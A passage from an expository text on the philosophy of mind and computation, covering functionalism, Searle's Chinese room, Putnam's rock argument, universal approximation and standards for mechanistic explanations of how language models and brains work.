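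If so, creatures with very different insides could all be in pain. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisability. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) describes it as one of the few points that most analytic philosophers agree on.

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to keep questions about a system's task apart from questions about its material. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. His own example was a cash register, and the shopper's sum works just as well:

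| Marr's level | Question | Answer for the two prices |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The sum, because that is what the shopper owes |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, and with what symbols? | Column by column in decimal digits, carrying 1 |
| Hardware | What physically performs the steps? | Pencil and paper, gears or a chip |

Different algorithms can compute the same thing. A child might add 47 and 38 by counting up 38 times from 47, and would also reach 85. Behaviour gives some clues to the algorithm, since counting takes longer when the second number is larger, and someone who forgets to carry will answer 75.

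McGrath and Russin argue that studying the hardware can help researchers work out the algorithm. Chess doesn't depend on what the pieces are made of, and people can play it with coconuts in the sand. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching games would benefit from noticing that all the pieces in the front row look alike, because this suggests that they move alike. Researchers who study the mind also have to infer the algorithm from what they observe, so facts about neurons, or about the units of an artificial network, can be evidence about it.

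### An argument that a network could think

Functionalism and the definition of computation fit together into an argument:

1. Cognition depends on a system's causal organisation, whatever its material.
2. Computation can capture that organisation.
3. Networks of simple units can realise any organisation that computation can capture.
4. Therefore a suitable network would have cognition.

The conclusion concerns a possible network. It can't be used to judge whether any existing language model is suitable, because the argument contains no test for the right organisation. Chalmers, who defends the premises about causal organisation and computation, also distinguishes the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind from the claim that computation provides a general framework for explaining what minds do. People often confuse the two, but a builder who copied a brain neuron by neuron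 might produce a mind without being able to explain anything about it.

### Whether the material matters

Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. Flying is not an organisational invariant, because an aeroplane can keep its internal organisation while on the ground. Digestion is not one either. If someone gradually replaced a stomach's parts with metal ones that interacted in the same pattern, the stomach would at some point stop breaking down food.

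Learning and belief look different, because they seem to consist in how a system's states affect one another. A functionalist can therefore say that systems with the same organisation share these mental states almost by definition. This does not hold for states that depend partly on a system's surroundings, such as knowledge. Someone who knows that it is raining stops knowing it when the rain stops, whatever happens in their brain.

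Conscious experience is a harder case, and Chalmers argues separately that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. Suppose neurons and silicon chips with the same organisation produced different experiences, and a brain's neurons were replaced with equivalent chips, a few at a time. Somewhere in the series, two systems would differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences, say of red and of blue. The chips that make the difference could be installed beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the person's experience from red to blue or back, but the organisation would stay the same, so the person would behave as before and never remark on the change. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experiences cannot differ. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology can reply that it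 is merely strange, because "noticing" the change here means a change in processing, which the set-up rules out.

The philosopher John Searle rejected the premise. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he pointed out that a computer simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza, however accurate it is. He thought that thinking was a biological process like digestion. Thirst, for instance, arises when the hormone angiotensin II acts on cells in the hypothalamus. Searle allowed that something other than living tissue might think, but only if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

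The strength of the comparison depends on the ability. A simulated stomach produces no nutrients, but a simulated adding machine produces real sums. Chalmers makes the general point that a simulation reproduces exactly those properties that depend only on organisation. Proving a theorem or planning a journey seems much closer to adding than to digesting, so the premise is fairly strong for intelligence in the sense of what a system can do, but weaker for anything that involves feeling. *The causal topography of cognition* (Harnad, 2012) replies to Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. But Harnad counts feeling as part of cognition, so the disagreement is partly about what needs explaining.

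### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known objection concerns understanding. In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories, and some researchers said that such programs understood the stories. Searle responded with a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program, because a computer does nothing more than he does in the room.

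In *Scientific American* in 1990, Searle argued that programs are purely formal, while minds have contents, or meanings. Formal symbols alone are not enough for meaning, he said, so programs alone are not enough for minds. Churchland and Churchland (1990), two philosophers who look to neuroscience for answers about the mind, replied in the same issue with *Could a machine think?* They objected that the claim about formal symbols is nearly the same as the conclusion, so almost all of its support has to come from the Chinese room story.

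The most common reply to the story is that Searle is only part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do everything in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

An objection from the philosopher David Cole, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, weakens this answer. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, how tall their correspondent is or what it had for breakfast. The replies will not describe Searle or express his memories or opinions, so if anyone understands Chinese here, it is someone other than Searle, even if both share one head. This doesn't prove that such a someone exists, but it does mean that Searle's failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence that nobody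 else does.

Searle also observed that he could read the same symbols as chess moves, and a third person could read them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols favours one reading over another. Defenders of a "robot reply" suggest that causal links to the world would determine the correct reading, since a symbol that a robot produces only when its camera is pointing at a hamburger is more likely to mean "hamburger" than "checkmate". Searle replied that a camera would only give him more digits to manipulate. Fodor thought that the right causal links could give symbols meaning, though he admitted that nobody knew which links those were.

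### The Chinese gym

Searle originally aimed his Chinese room argument at programs made of explicit rules. Churchland and Churchland agreed that such programs were unlikely to think, but on the grounds that they had done badly at things brains do quickly. They argued that Searle's objection doesn't apply to brain-like networks because these don't work by applying rules to symbols, although they may learn to do so.

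Searle therefore moved the story to a gym, where people who speak only English play the parts of the units and connections in a network. Together they produce good answers in Chinese, but none of them understands the language. He added that a serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can compute anything that a parallel network can, so the man in the room could do the network's work alone.

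A language model with 100 billion weights in use performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A person who did one of these operations every second, without sleeping, would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token.

However, the fact that no person in the crowd understands Chinese doesn't show that the crowd doesn't. Churchland and Churchland pointed out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. Copeland's *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* also argues that the new version is fallacious. The Churchlands added that a faithful copy of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, one for each neuron and one for each connection, which is more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought we should expect such a crowd to think if it were connected faithfully, but allowed that their theory of the brain might be wrong.

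Searle's point about serial machines doesn't justify the inference. He counts two machines as equivalent if they compute the same function, but adding by carrying and adding by counting up also compute the same function, and they share very little organisation. If the man in the room instead imitates the network unit by unit, keeping a slip of paper for each, Chalmers would say that the organisation is present among the slips and the man only keeps it running. The story cannot show that Chalmers is wrong, because whether such an organisation would understand is the question in dispute.

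The Churchlands distrusted the appeal to what seems obvious. They imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light is an electromagnetic wave. The critic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees nothing and declares the theory refuted. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. A room that takes thousands of years to produce one word may mislead our intuition in the same way.

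Searle replied that the theory of light describes physical causes, whereas symbols as such have no causal powers. If we consider only the formal program, the analogy with light therefore fails. If we consider the physics of the machine, then its material produces the effects, and believers in computation say the material is irrelevant. This is probably his best reply, but it overlooks that different materials can share the same pattern of causes. Such a pattern is still physical, since levers really do move wheels. Chalmers makes the same point by distinguishing a program, which is a formal object, from its implementation, which is a running physical machine.

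### Whether a rock computes

Implementing a computation can explain cognition only if few physical systems implement it. Searle claimed elsewhere that his wall could, on a suitable interpretation, count as running WordStar, an early word processor. Hilary Putnam, who helped found functionalism and later turned against it, published a proof in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. If he was right, a rock carries out any computation that a brain does, so computation cannot be what distinguishes things with minds from things without them.

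*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof using a rock observed for seven minutes and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Gravity and radiation from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore use "A" for every condition of the rock in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for every condition in the second, fourth and sixth. Under these labels the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires.

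Chalmers replied to Putnam that a system implements an automaton only if it would move to the correct next state from any of the automaton's states, including those it never enters. By Putnam's method, one could label three successive minutes of a rock's existence "nothing to carry", "1 to carry" and "nothing to carry", and claim that the rock had added 47 and 38. But if the numbers had been 41 and 38, an adding machine would have had nothing to carry after the first column, while the rock would have behaved just as it did before.

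He then found that this reply no longer works if the rock has a few extra parts. If one part of a system runs like a clock and another, like a dial, stays wherever it is set, there are enough combinations of clock and dial positions to label every state of any automaton that takes no input. Automata with inputs are harder to match, but a system that has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs will implement any automaton with the same outputs. For example, a device that always outputs 0 would, with a dial and a record of its inputs, count as running an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result.

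Chalmers concluded that automata with undivided states are unsuitable for describing minds. He replaced them with automata whose states have many parts, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and be able to vary independently. With 1,000 parts and 10 values for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and the system must be disposed to make the right transition from every one of them. There is no reason to think a wall meets this condition.

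Bishop (2002) disagreed in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He argued that a rock still goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton over a limited period, and that it is odd for what a system experiences now to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. This objection may have force against theories of consciousness, but it has little against computational explanations of abilities, because being able to add means, in part, that one would have answered correctly if the numbers had been different.

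The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. On his account, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to turn some states into others according to a rule that could apply to states of many different materials. A rock has no such function, so it cannot malfunction the way an adding machine does when it gives a wrong sum. This excludes rocks without the need to count states, but it requires a theory of what gives a thing its function, and philosophers disagree about that as well.

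Chalmers accepts that a system can carry out several computations at once, even under strict conditions. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that a single system could therefore have two different minds. This would be a problem for the claim that computation is sufficient for a mind, but less of a problem for the claim that it helps explain what a system does.

### Brette's case against the brain as a computer

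Some neuroscientists think that talk of computation misdescribes the brain. Romain Brette, a computational neuroscientist, argues this in his book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026). In his summary of the book, also titled *The brain, in theory*, he objects that the field has borrowed its main ideas from engineering. Engineers use knowledge to build things for a purpose and according to a plan, whereas brains came about through natural selection, which has no plan.

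In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, Brette also argues that a computer is by definition programmable, so some part of it must be open to arbitrary changes in pursuit of a goal. In a brain, the obvious candidates are the strengths of its synapses, but neither evolution nor learning can set these arbitrarily. The genome contains no map of individual synapses, and mutations have unspecific effects, such as a larger brain. Learning does change synapses, but according to its own laws, which is why a cat can't program itself to play chess. In McCulloch and Pitts's networks, the modeller separates activations, which vary while the model runs, from weights, which are chosen beforehand. A brain has no such division, since its synapses change as part of the same process as everything else.

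Most of this is compatible with the computational theory of mind, which requires brains to compute but not to be programmable. A mechanical adding machine, for example, computes sums without being programmable. Chalmers considers it quite unimportant whether the brain counts as a computer, and Brette himself notes that the debate is mostly about whether the brain computes. He quotes Marr, who granted that the brain is a computer in a sense but thought that "to say this without qualification is misleading".

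Changing synapses are not a problem in principle either, because an automaton can have one part for each neuron's activity and another for each synapse's strength, with rules for how each part changes. The argument from engineering also seems to prove too much, since the same reasoning would imply that the heart does not pump blood because no engineer designed it.

People build language models for a purpose, and the models' weights normally stay fixed during use. Brette finds these properties missing in brains. If he is right, brains may not compute even though language models do, and a computational account of a model would tell us little about people.

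Another of Brette's arguments is harder to answer. *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) points out that planets obey laws without following an algorithm, because their motion doesn't break down into a finite set of elementary operations. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, he writes that one might liken a row of falling dominoes to an algorithm, but not a tent that collapses when someone pushes it, even though physics describes both. Neurons may be more like the tent. The standard equations for a neuron's voltage describe continuous change, and a computer that solves them takes steps that the neuron doesn't. Living tissue also keeps producing and replacing its own parts, so a fixed list of parts may not describe it for long.

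Chalmers answers the point about continuous change by arguing that a description in small steps can approximate a continuous process as closely as anyone likes. Because brains are noisy, he adds, no mental ability can depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. If the parts change, one can presumably describe the system in terms of smaller parts.

These replies preserve the premise that computation can capture the brain's organisation by making it easy to satisfy. With small enough parts and enough decimal places, computation can capture the organisation of the solar system too. Chalmers calls his position "minimal computationalism" and says that, unlike stronger versions, it is not a bold empirical hypothesis. It is compatible with nearly any theory of how the brain works. To answer Brette, anyone who makes the bolder claim that the brain runs a particular algorithm still has to say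 which events in the tissue are the algorithm's elementary steps.

### What universality leaves unexplained

The remaining premise was that networks of simple units can realise any organisation that computation can capture. For networks with loops this is reasonable, since McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can step through the states of any finite automaton, and a small group of them could play each part of a more complex one. People who defend the power of neural networks usually cite a different result, the theorem about a single wide hidden layer. George Cybenko and others proved this universal approximation theorem in 1989, for networks whose output is

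g(x) = Σ vᵢ f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ belong to hidden neuron i, and vᵢ is the weight on its output. According to the theorem, with enough hidden neurons and the right weights, g can match any continuous function to within any margin of error above zero over the whole of a bounded range of inputs (endpoints included). Later work showed that this holds for almost any f that isn't a polynomial.

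A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose a network has to compute x² for x between 0 and 1, with an error of at most 0.1. It can do this with four hidden neurons that use a step function and switch on when x passes 0.447, 0.632, 0.775 and 0.894, the points where x² reaches 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The output starts at 0.1, and each active neuron adds 0.2. For x = 0.7, two neurons are on and the output is 0.5, while the correct value is 0.49. The network approximates the curve with a staircase, and it needs 49 neurons instead of four to reduce the error to 0.01.

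This network approximates x² by picking the nearest answer from a stored list, without multiplying x by itself. It fails outside the range the list covers. For x = 3, for example, it outputs 0.9 instead of 9. The number of answers it must store also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. If a staircase divides each of 20 inputs into ten ranges, it has 10²⁰ combinations to cover. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

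The theorem belongs at Marr's computational level, the highest of his three, because it concerns which outputs go with which inputs. But the argument that networks think depends on their having the right internal organisation, and a vast lookup table could produce the same outputs without it.

Universality is also too common to explain much. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, but no one thinks polynomials explain thought. Brette observes that a heap of transistors could also compute any computable function if someone wired it correctly.

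Churchland and Churchland describe how early AI researchers were encouraged by the proof that an ordinary computer can, with enough time and memory, compute anything that a set of rules can specify. The researchers inferred that how the brain works didn't matter and that they only had to write the right program. The proof was correct, but it gave them no reason to expect either the successes or the failures of their programs, which struggled for decades with tasks that brains do in a moment.

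The theorem also doesn't show whether a network that adds 47 and 38 correctly does something like carrying a 1 or something more like climbing a staircase, which depends on the network's weights.

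## What a mechanistic explanation has to show

Suppose a language model answers 85 when asked for 47 + 38, and a researcher claims that it got there by carrying a 1. The right answer doesn't prove this, because a model that counted up or looked up a stored answer would also reach 85. Philosophers of science have worked out fairly detailed standards for claims like this one about what happens inside a system, mostly by studying biology.

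### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. A mechanistic explanation of something describes the mechanism that produces it.

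One of their examples is the start of the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, which the artificial neuron reduces to a bare threshold. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. The cell's membrane contains channels, proteins that can let sodium ions through. Each channel has a corkscrew-shaped part with evenly spaced positive charges. The process then runs as follows:

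1. A voltage change spreading along the membrane makes the inside less negative, which pushes the positive charges outwards.
2. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore.
3. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein move into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions flow in, because they are more concentrated outside and because the negative interior attracts them. The inside peaks at roughly 50 millivolts positive.

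Organisation matters as much as the parts do. If the same proteins floated inside the cell instead of sitting in its membrane, they would not affect its voltage. The explanation also has to show how each step produces the next, so it would be incomplete if it left out how the voltage change opens the pore.

Explanations have to stop somewhere, and Machamer and colleagues note that where they stop depends on the field. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions rather than continuing down to quantum physics. Someone explaining a language model's arithmetic could reasonably stop at the multiplication and addition of numbers.

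Craver developed standards for mechanistic explanations in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists the main ones. An explanation must do more than redescribe the phenomenon, as in saying that a drug causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue". It must include the factors that matter and leave out those that don't. It must also describe how the mechanism really works, be complete enough for its purpose, and make sense to people with the right background.

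### Prediction, law and sketch

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve pulse. They wrote the membrane's conductance for sodium, meaning how easily sodium gets through, as

g = G · m³ · h

where G is the maximum and m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, the conductance is 0.125 × 0.6, or 7.5 per cent of the maximum. The equations matched recorded pulses very well, but nobody knew what m and h stood for in the membrane. One can read m³ as the chance that three separate particles are all in the right place. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for any such picture. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, use this case to show that a model can predict very well without explaining. In the same way, someone could fit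 a curve to a language model's errors on longer and longer sums and predict its error rate without knowing how it adds.

Citing a law doesn't supply a mechanism either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare two answers to why a metal rod gets longer when heated. One is that all metals expand when heated. The other is that the rod's atoms vibrate more strongly, which increases the average distance between them. An engineer can use the law to calculate the new length, but the law adds only that other rods behave the same way.

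A mechanism sketch comes closer, but it leaves out some of the mechanism's structure. Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into smaller tasks, and in 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that such analyses are mechanism sketches. An example for a language model is "The model adds the right-hand digits, stores the carry and adds it to the next column". This may well be true, but it doesn't identify the parts of the model that do the adding and storing. It also differs from a deliberate simplification such as "DNA makes RNA makes protein", because biologists know the details that the simplification omits.

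Behaviour can help researchers choose between sketches. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend looking for error patterns typical of a particular algorithm, such as answers 10 too small because of a forgotten carry.

### Changing one thing at a time

To turn a sketch into an explanation, researchers need to know which parts cause what. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else stays fixed. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Lowering the air pressure does move the needle, so air pressure is a cause of the barometer's reading.

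Now suppose that a researcher finds an activation inside a language model that is 1 when the right-hand digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. It could be a by-product that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner compare such findings to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right instruments, someone might read the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. To find out whether the activation works as a carry, the researcher has to change it:

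| Sum | Normal activation | Forced activation | Answer if it is the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38 | 1 | 0 | 75 instead of 85 |
| 41 + 38 | 0 | 1 | 89 instead of 79 |

If the answers change in this way, the activation works as a carry. If they turn into nonsense, the activation affects the model's output, but probably for some other reason.

If the answers don't change, the researcher can't conclude that the activation does nothing, because another part of the model may compensate when the activation is switched off. Researchers have seen this happen in language models. This is why Woodward's condition about keeping everything else fixed is important. If the researcher holds that other part at its original value and then switches off the activation, the answer should change.

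The test can also count things that aren't part of the mechanism, such as the computer's power supply, because cutting the power changes the answer too. Craver therefore proposed that something is a component of a mechanism only if changing it changes the performance and changing the performance changes it. Asking for 47 + 38 instead of 41 + 38 switches the carry from 0 to 1 but doesn't change how the power supply works, so the power supply fails the second condition.

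### "It is a neural network" and a printout of every weight

We can apply these standards to two simple explanations of why the model answered 85. The first is that it is a neural network. This is also true of an untrained model, and would still be true if the model had answered 75. Nobody could use it to work out what would have changed the answer.

A statement as general as "DNA makes RNA makes protein", which covers nearly all life on Earth, can still explain something because it specifies steps, and biologists can say what happens when a step changes. "It is a neural network" doesn't specify any steps particular to addition. It does better at explaining properties that many networks share, such as the resistance to damage that Rosenblatt deduced.

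A printout of every weight has the opposite fault. For a model with 100 billion weights, printed 500 to a page on both sides of the paper, the stack would be about 10 kilometres high. Anyone who also knew the model's design could in principle use the printout to calculate the model's answer to any sum and the effect of any intervention.

Philosophers disagree about whether this would explain anything. Millière and Buckner write that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless for explaining its behaviour in specific contexts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a full trace (a record of every calculation the network performs on one input) as an explanation that is always available. They call it a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but add that it is typically not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

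Part of this dispute is about the word "explanation". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some philosophers use it for the causal structure itself, whether or not anyone grasps it, and others for a description that conveys that structure. But there is also a disagreement of substance, which a very small network makes clear. The three-neuron network for "exclusive or" has only nine weights and biases, and its whole printout is

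1, 1, −0.5

1, 1, −1.5

1, −1, −0.5

For the input (1, 1), the three sums are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the neurons output 1, 1 and 0. This trace proves that the answer is 0, but saying that the AND neuron cancels the OR neuron better explains why it is 0 and not 1. It also makes it obvious that silencing the AND neuron would change the answer to 1.

A patient reader can work out how nine weights produce a sum from a printout alone, but with 100 billion weights, working that out is most of the work of explaining the sum. The printout doesn't separate the weights that matter for this sum from those that don't, so it fails Craver's standard of relevance even for a reader with perfect memory. It is better described as complete data from which someone might extract an explanation.

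### Whether a network is a mechanism

All this assumes that a neural network contains mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. A strict mechanist might object that mechanisms have physical parts, whereas a language model's "neurons" are usually numbers in large tables, with no transistors permanently assigned to them. Rabiza (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a chapter on explainable AI, that deep networks count as mechanisms anyway.

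Rabiza gives two arguments. First, a description of a network can serve as a mechanism sketch that omits the hardware. It still limits what the hardware can be, because any machine that runs the network must distinguish the network's different values. Second, Piccinini's account of computation depends on function rather than material. It covers even an unbuilt Turing machine, because the machine's tape and processing device have specific functions.

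Rabiza also describes an experiment that is perhaps more persuasive than either argument. At OpenAI in 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how an image-recognition network detects curves, then used their account to set the weights of a blank network by hand. The handmade curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. Rebuilding part of a network this way would be hard if the network had no working parts to find.

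The objection about hardware also matters little for the sum. The same weights on a different chip should give the same answer, so the chip doesn't explain why the model output 85 rather than 75. Rabiza accepts that explanations at this level will miss faults caused by the hardware.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use similar ideas to define mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks. In their definition, its explanations have four properties:

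- They are model-level: they explain the probabilities that the network gives to the next token, as opposed to the behaviour of a larger system that includes the network.
- They are ontic, which means that they refer to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this test.
- They are causal-mechanistic, so they follow the process from input to output without gaps.
- They are falsifiable: evidence could show them to be wrong.

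An explanation should match the model's activations at each layer as well as its final output. If the model carries a 1 when adding, an explanation in which it counts up from 47 would predict the right answer but the wrong activations.

The model-level condition seriously limits what a mechanistic explanation can cover. An assistant that searches the web, runs programs and writes thousands of tokens before it answers is a system with a language model inside it. A perfect account of how the network produces each token might still leave much of what the assistant does unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit. They also point out that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's workings, but they offer no argument for it.

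Some argue that each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to uncover, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the real one, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control its output or detect deception.

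Researchers also give other kinds of explanation. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies them by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation, and applies this taxonomy to in-context learning and grokking. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Grokking happens when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Anyone explaining grokking has to follow the weights through training, but someone explaining how a model computes 47 + 38 can study a single run with fixed weights, so neither explanation could replace the other.

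### Language models as explanations of people

Linguists and neuroscientists also use language models as scientific models of people, and then the inside of the language model has to correspond to something in the brain. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations between the parts. Philosophers call this the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. Hodgkin and Huxley's m meets this requirement only if something in the membrane behaves as m does.

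Some philosophers think that this excludes good explanations. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, discusses a mathematical model that shows why neurons with different molecular make-up start firing in the same way, and argues that the mechanist account can't accommodate it. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, finds a similar difficulty with computations that recur across the brain, such as dividing a neuron's response by the total activity of its neighbours. Defenders of 3M reply that 3M requires only some details of the mechanism, and that adding more doesn't always improve an explanation. But this doesn't fully answer Ross, whose example explains behaviour that different mechanisms share.

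Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a looser version in 2024, called 3M++. As Suzuki and Sugawara describe it, the model must run on the same kind of input as the brain, perform the relevant task and predict the pattern of behaviour. Its internal states must also map onto the brain's through the same kinds of transformation that map one individual's brain onto another's. No two monkeys have identical neurons, but the response of a neuron in one might roughly equal 0.7 times the response of one neuron in the other plus 0.3 times that of a second. Equally simple sums should connect the network to the brain. If any relabelling were allowed, almost any system would meet this condition, for the same reason that Putnam could find every computation in a rock.

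Cao and Yamins think certain image-recognition networks meet the standard for a mechanistic explanation. These networks sort natural photographs and make errors similar to those of people and other primates. Their lower, middle and higher layers best predict activity in successive areas of the visual system.

### How-possibly and how-actually

A how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that produces something, while a how-possibly explanation only shows one way it could happen. Suzuki and Sugawara illustrate how-possibly explanation with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind, for example fewer than a third. The two kinds ended up in separate areas, even though the rule allowed mixed areas. The model undermined the belief that segregation requires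 strong prejudice, but it didn't show why any real city is segregated.

Researchers can use language models to test claims about language in the same way. Many linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition argue that the language children hear is too limited and incomplete for them to learn complex grammar without strong inborn constraints. If a network without those constraints learns the grammar, the constraints are not strictly necessary.

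The results so far are mixed. One test uses sentences such as "Which report did you file without reading?", where "which report" is the object of both verbs. Ziv and colleagues reported in 2025 that many language models do poorly on such constructions, and often learn patterns that no known human language uses more easily than natural ones. Johnsen found in the same year that models trained to follow instructions could generally judge sentences in line with their grammatical structure.

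The value of any such result also depends on how the model learned. By about age 13, children have acquired their language from fewer than 100 million words, while standard language models train on thousands of times more. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, the best models scored about as well as much larger ones on tests of grammar and understanding. These models are a better counterexample, but many of the top ones went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times, which no child does.

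Steven Piantadosi argues that the success of language models refutes Chomsky's approach. Suzuki and Sugawara object that he mistakes a possible route to grammar for the one people actually take. They apply the two conditions of 3M++ to judge whether language models provide a how-actually explanation of human language, and conclude that current models fall short.

One problem is that language models don't fully predict how people read. A word's surprisal is the loss a model would incur on it in pre-training, which is higher for less expected words. People tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly, as one would expect if they were also predicting the next word. But readers typically stumble at "fell" in "The horse raced past the barn fell", and Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that surprisal systematically underestimates the difficulty of sentences like this. Larger models may not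 help, since Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that surprisal from larger models matched reading times less well.

The other problem is how to match a model to the brain. For vision, researchers can compare a network's layers with a fairly well-understood series of stages in the brain. For language, neuroscientists don't even agree on the boundaries of basic regions such as Broca's area. Suzuki and Sugawara therefore see no settled standard for judging a match, whatever the recordings show. The reading-time results are evidence against current models, but without such a standard, researchers couldn't confirm even a correct model.

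They suggest placing language models on a continuum from how-possibly to how-actually explanations, with the BabyLM models further along than most. The continuum describes the evidence well. But a model that learns from as many words as a child does may still process sentences in a way no child does, so training on less text brings it closer to a how-actually explanation only if its internal workings also become more like a person's.

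## Do networks explain thinking, or only implement symbolic rules?

When we say that a language model carries a 1 as it adds, we describe it as following a rule. Connectionists and their critics have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks follow rules at all. They also disagree about whether the rules or the network would explain the behaviour if networks did follow rules.

Symbolic accounts hold that thinking is the application of rules to structured expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) calls such accounts "Classical" and defines them by two conditions. First, mental representations can contain other representations as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and how they fit together. Second, mental processes depend on this structure. For example, a machine might write P on its tape whenever "P and Q" appears there.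 Given "It is raining and the bus is late", it writes "It is raining". The rule works for any P and Q because it depends only on the expression's form.

A distributed representation is a pattern of activation over many units, each of which also helps to represent other things. In Hinton's family-tree network, six units encoded all 24 people. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it structure in their sense. The pattern for "P and Q" may have no part that means P. The network would then need to learn separate connections to get from "P and Q" to P and from "R and S" to R.

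### The past tense debate

English verbs provided an early test. Young children usually start with a few correct past tenses, such as "came" and "went". Later they also say "comed" and "goed", and can supply "ricked" as the past tense of the invented verb "rick". Eventually they settle on the correct irregular forms. Many psychologists took the middle stage as evidence that children had acquired a rule.

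In 1986, during the connectionist revival, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* offered an alternative by comparing language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on each other, and the rule isn't written anywhere in the wax.

Their network had 460 input units for a verb's basic form, 460 output units for its past tense, and no hidden layer. Each unit stood for a sequence of three sound features, such as a stop consonant, a vowel and a nasal. The network learned by the perceptron rule, except that its output units fired probabilistically instead of at a fixed threshold.

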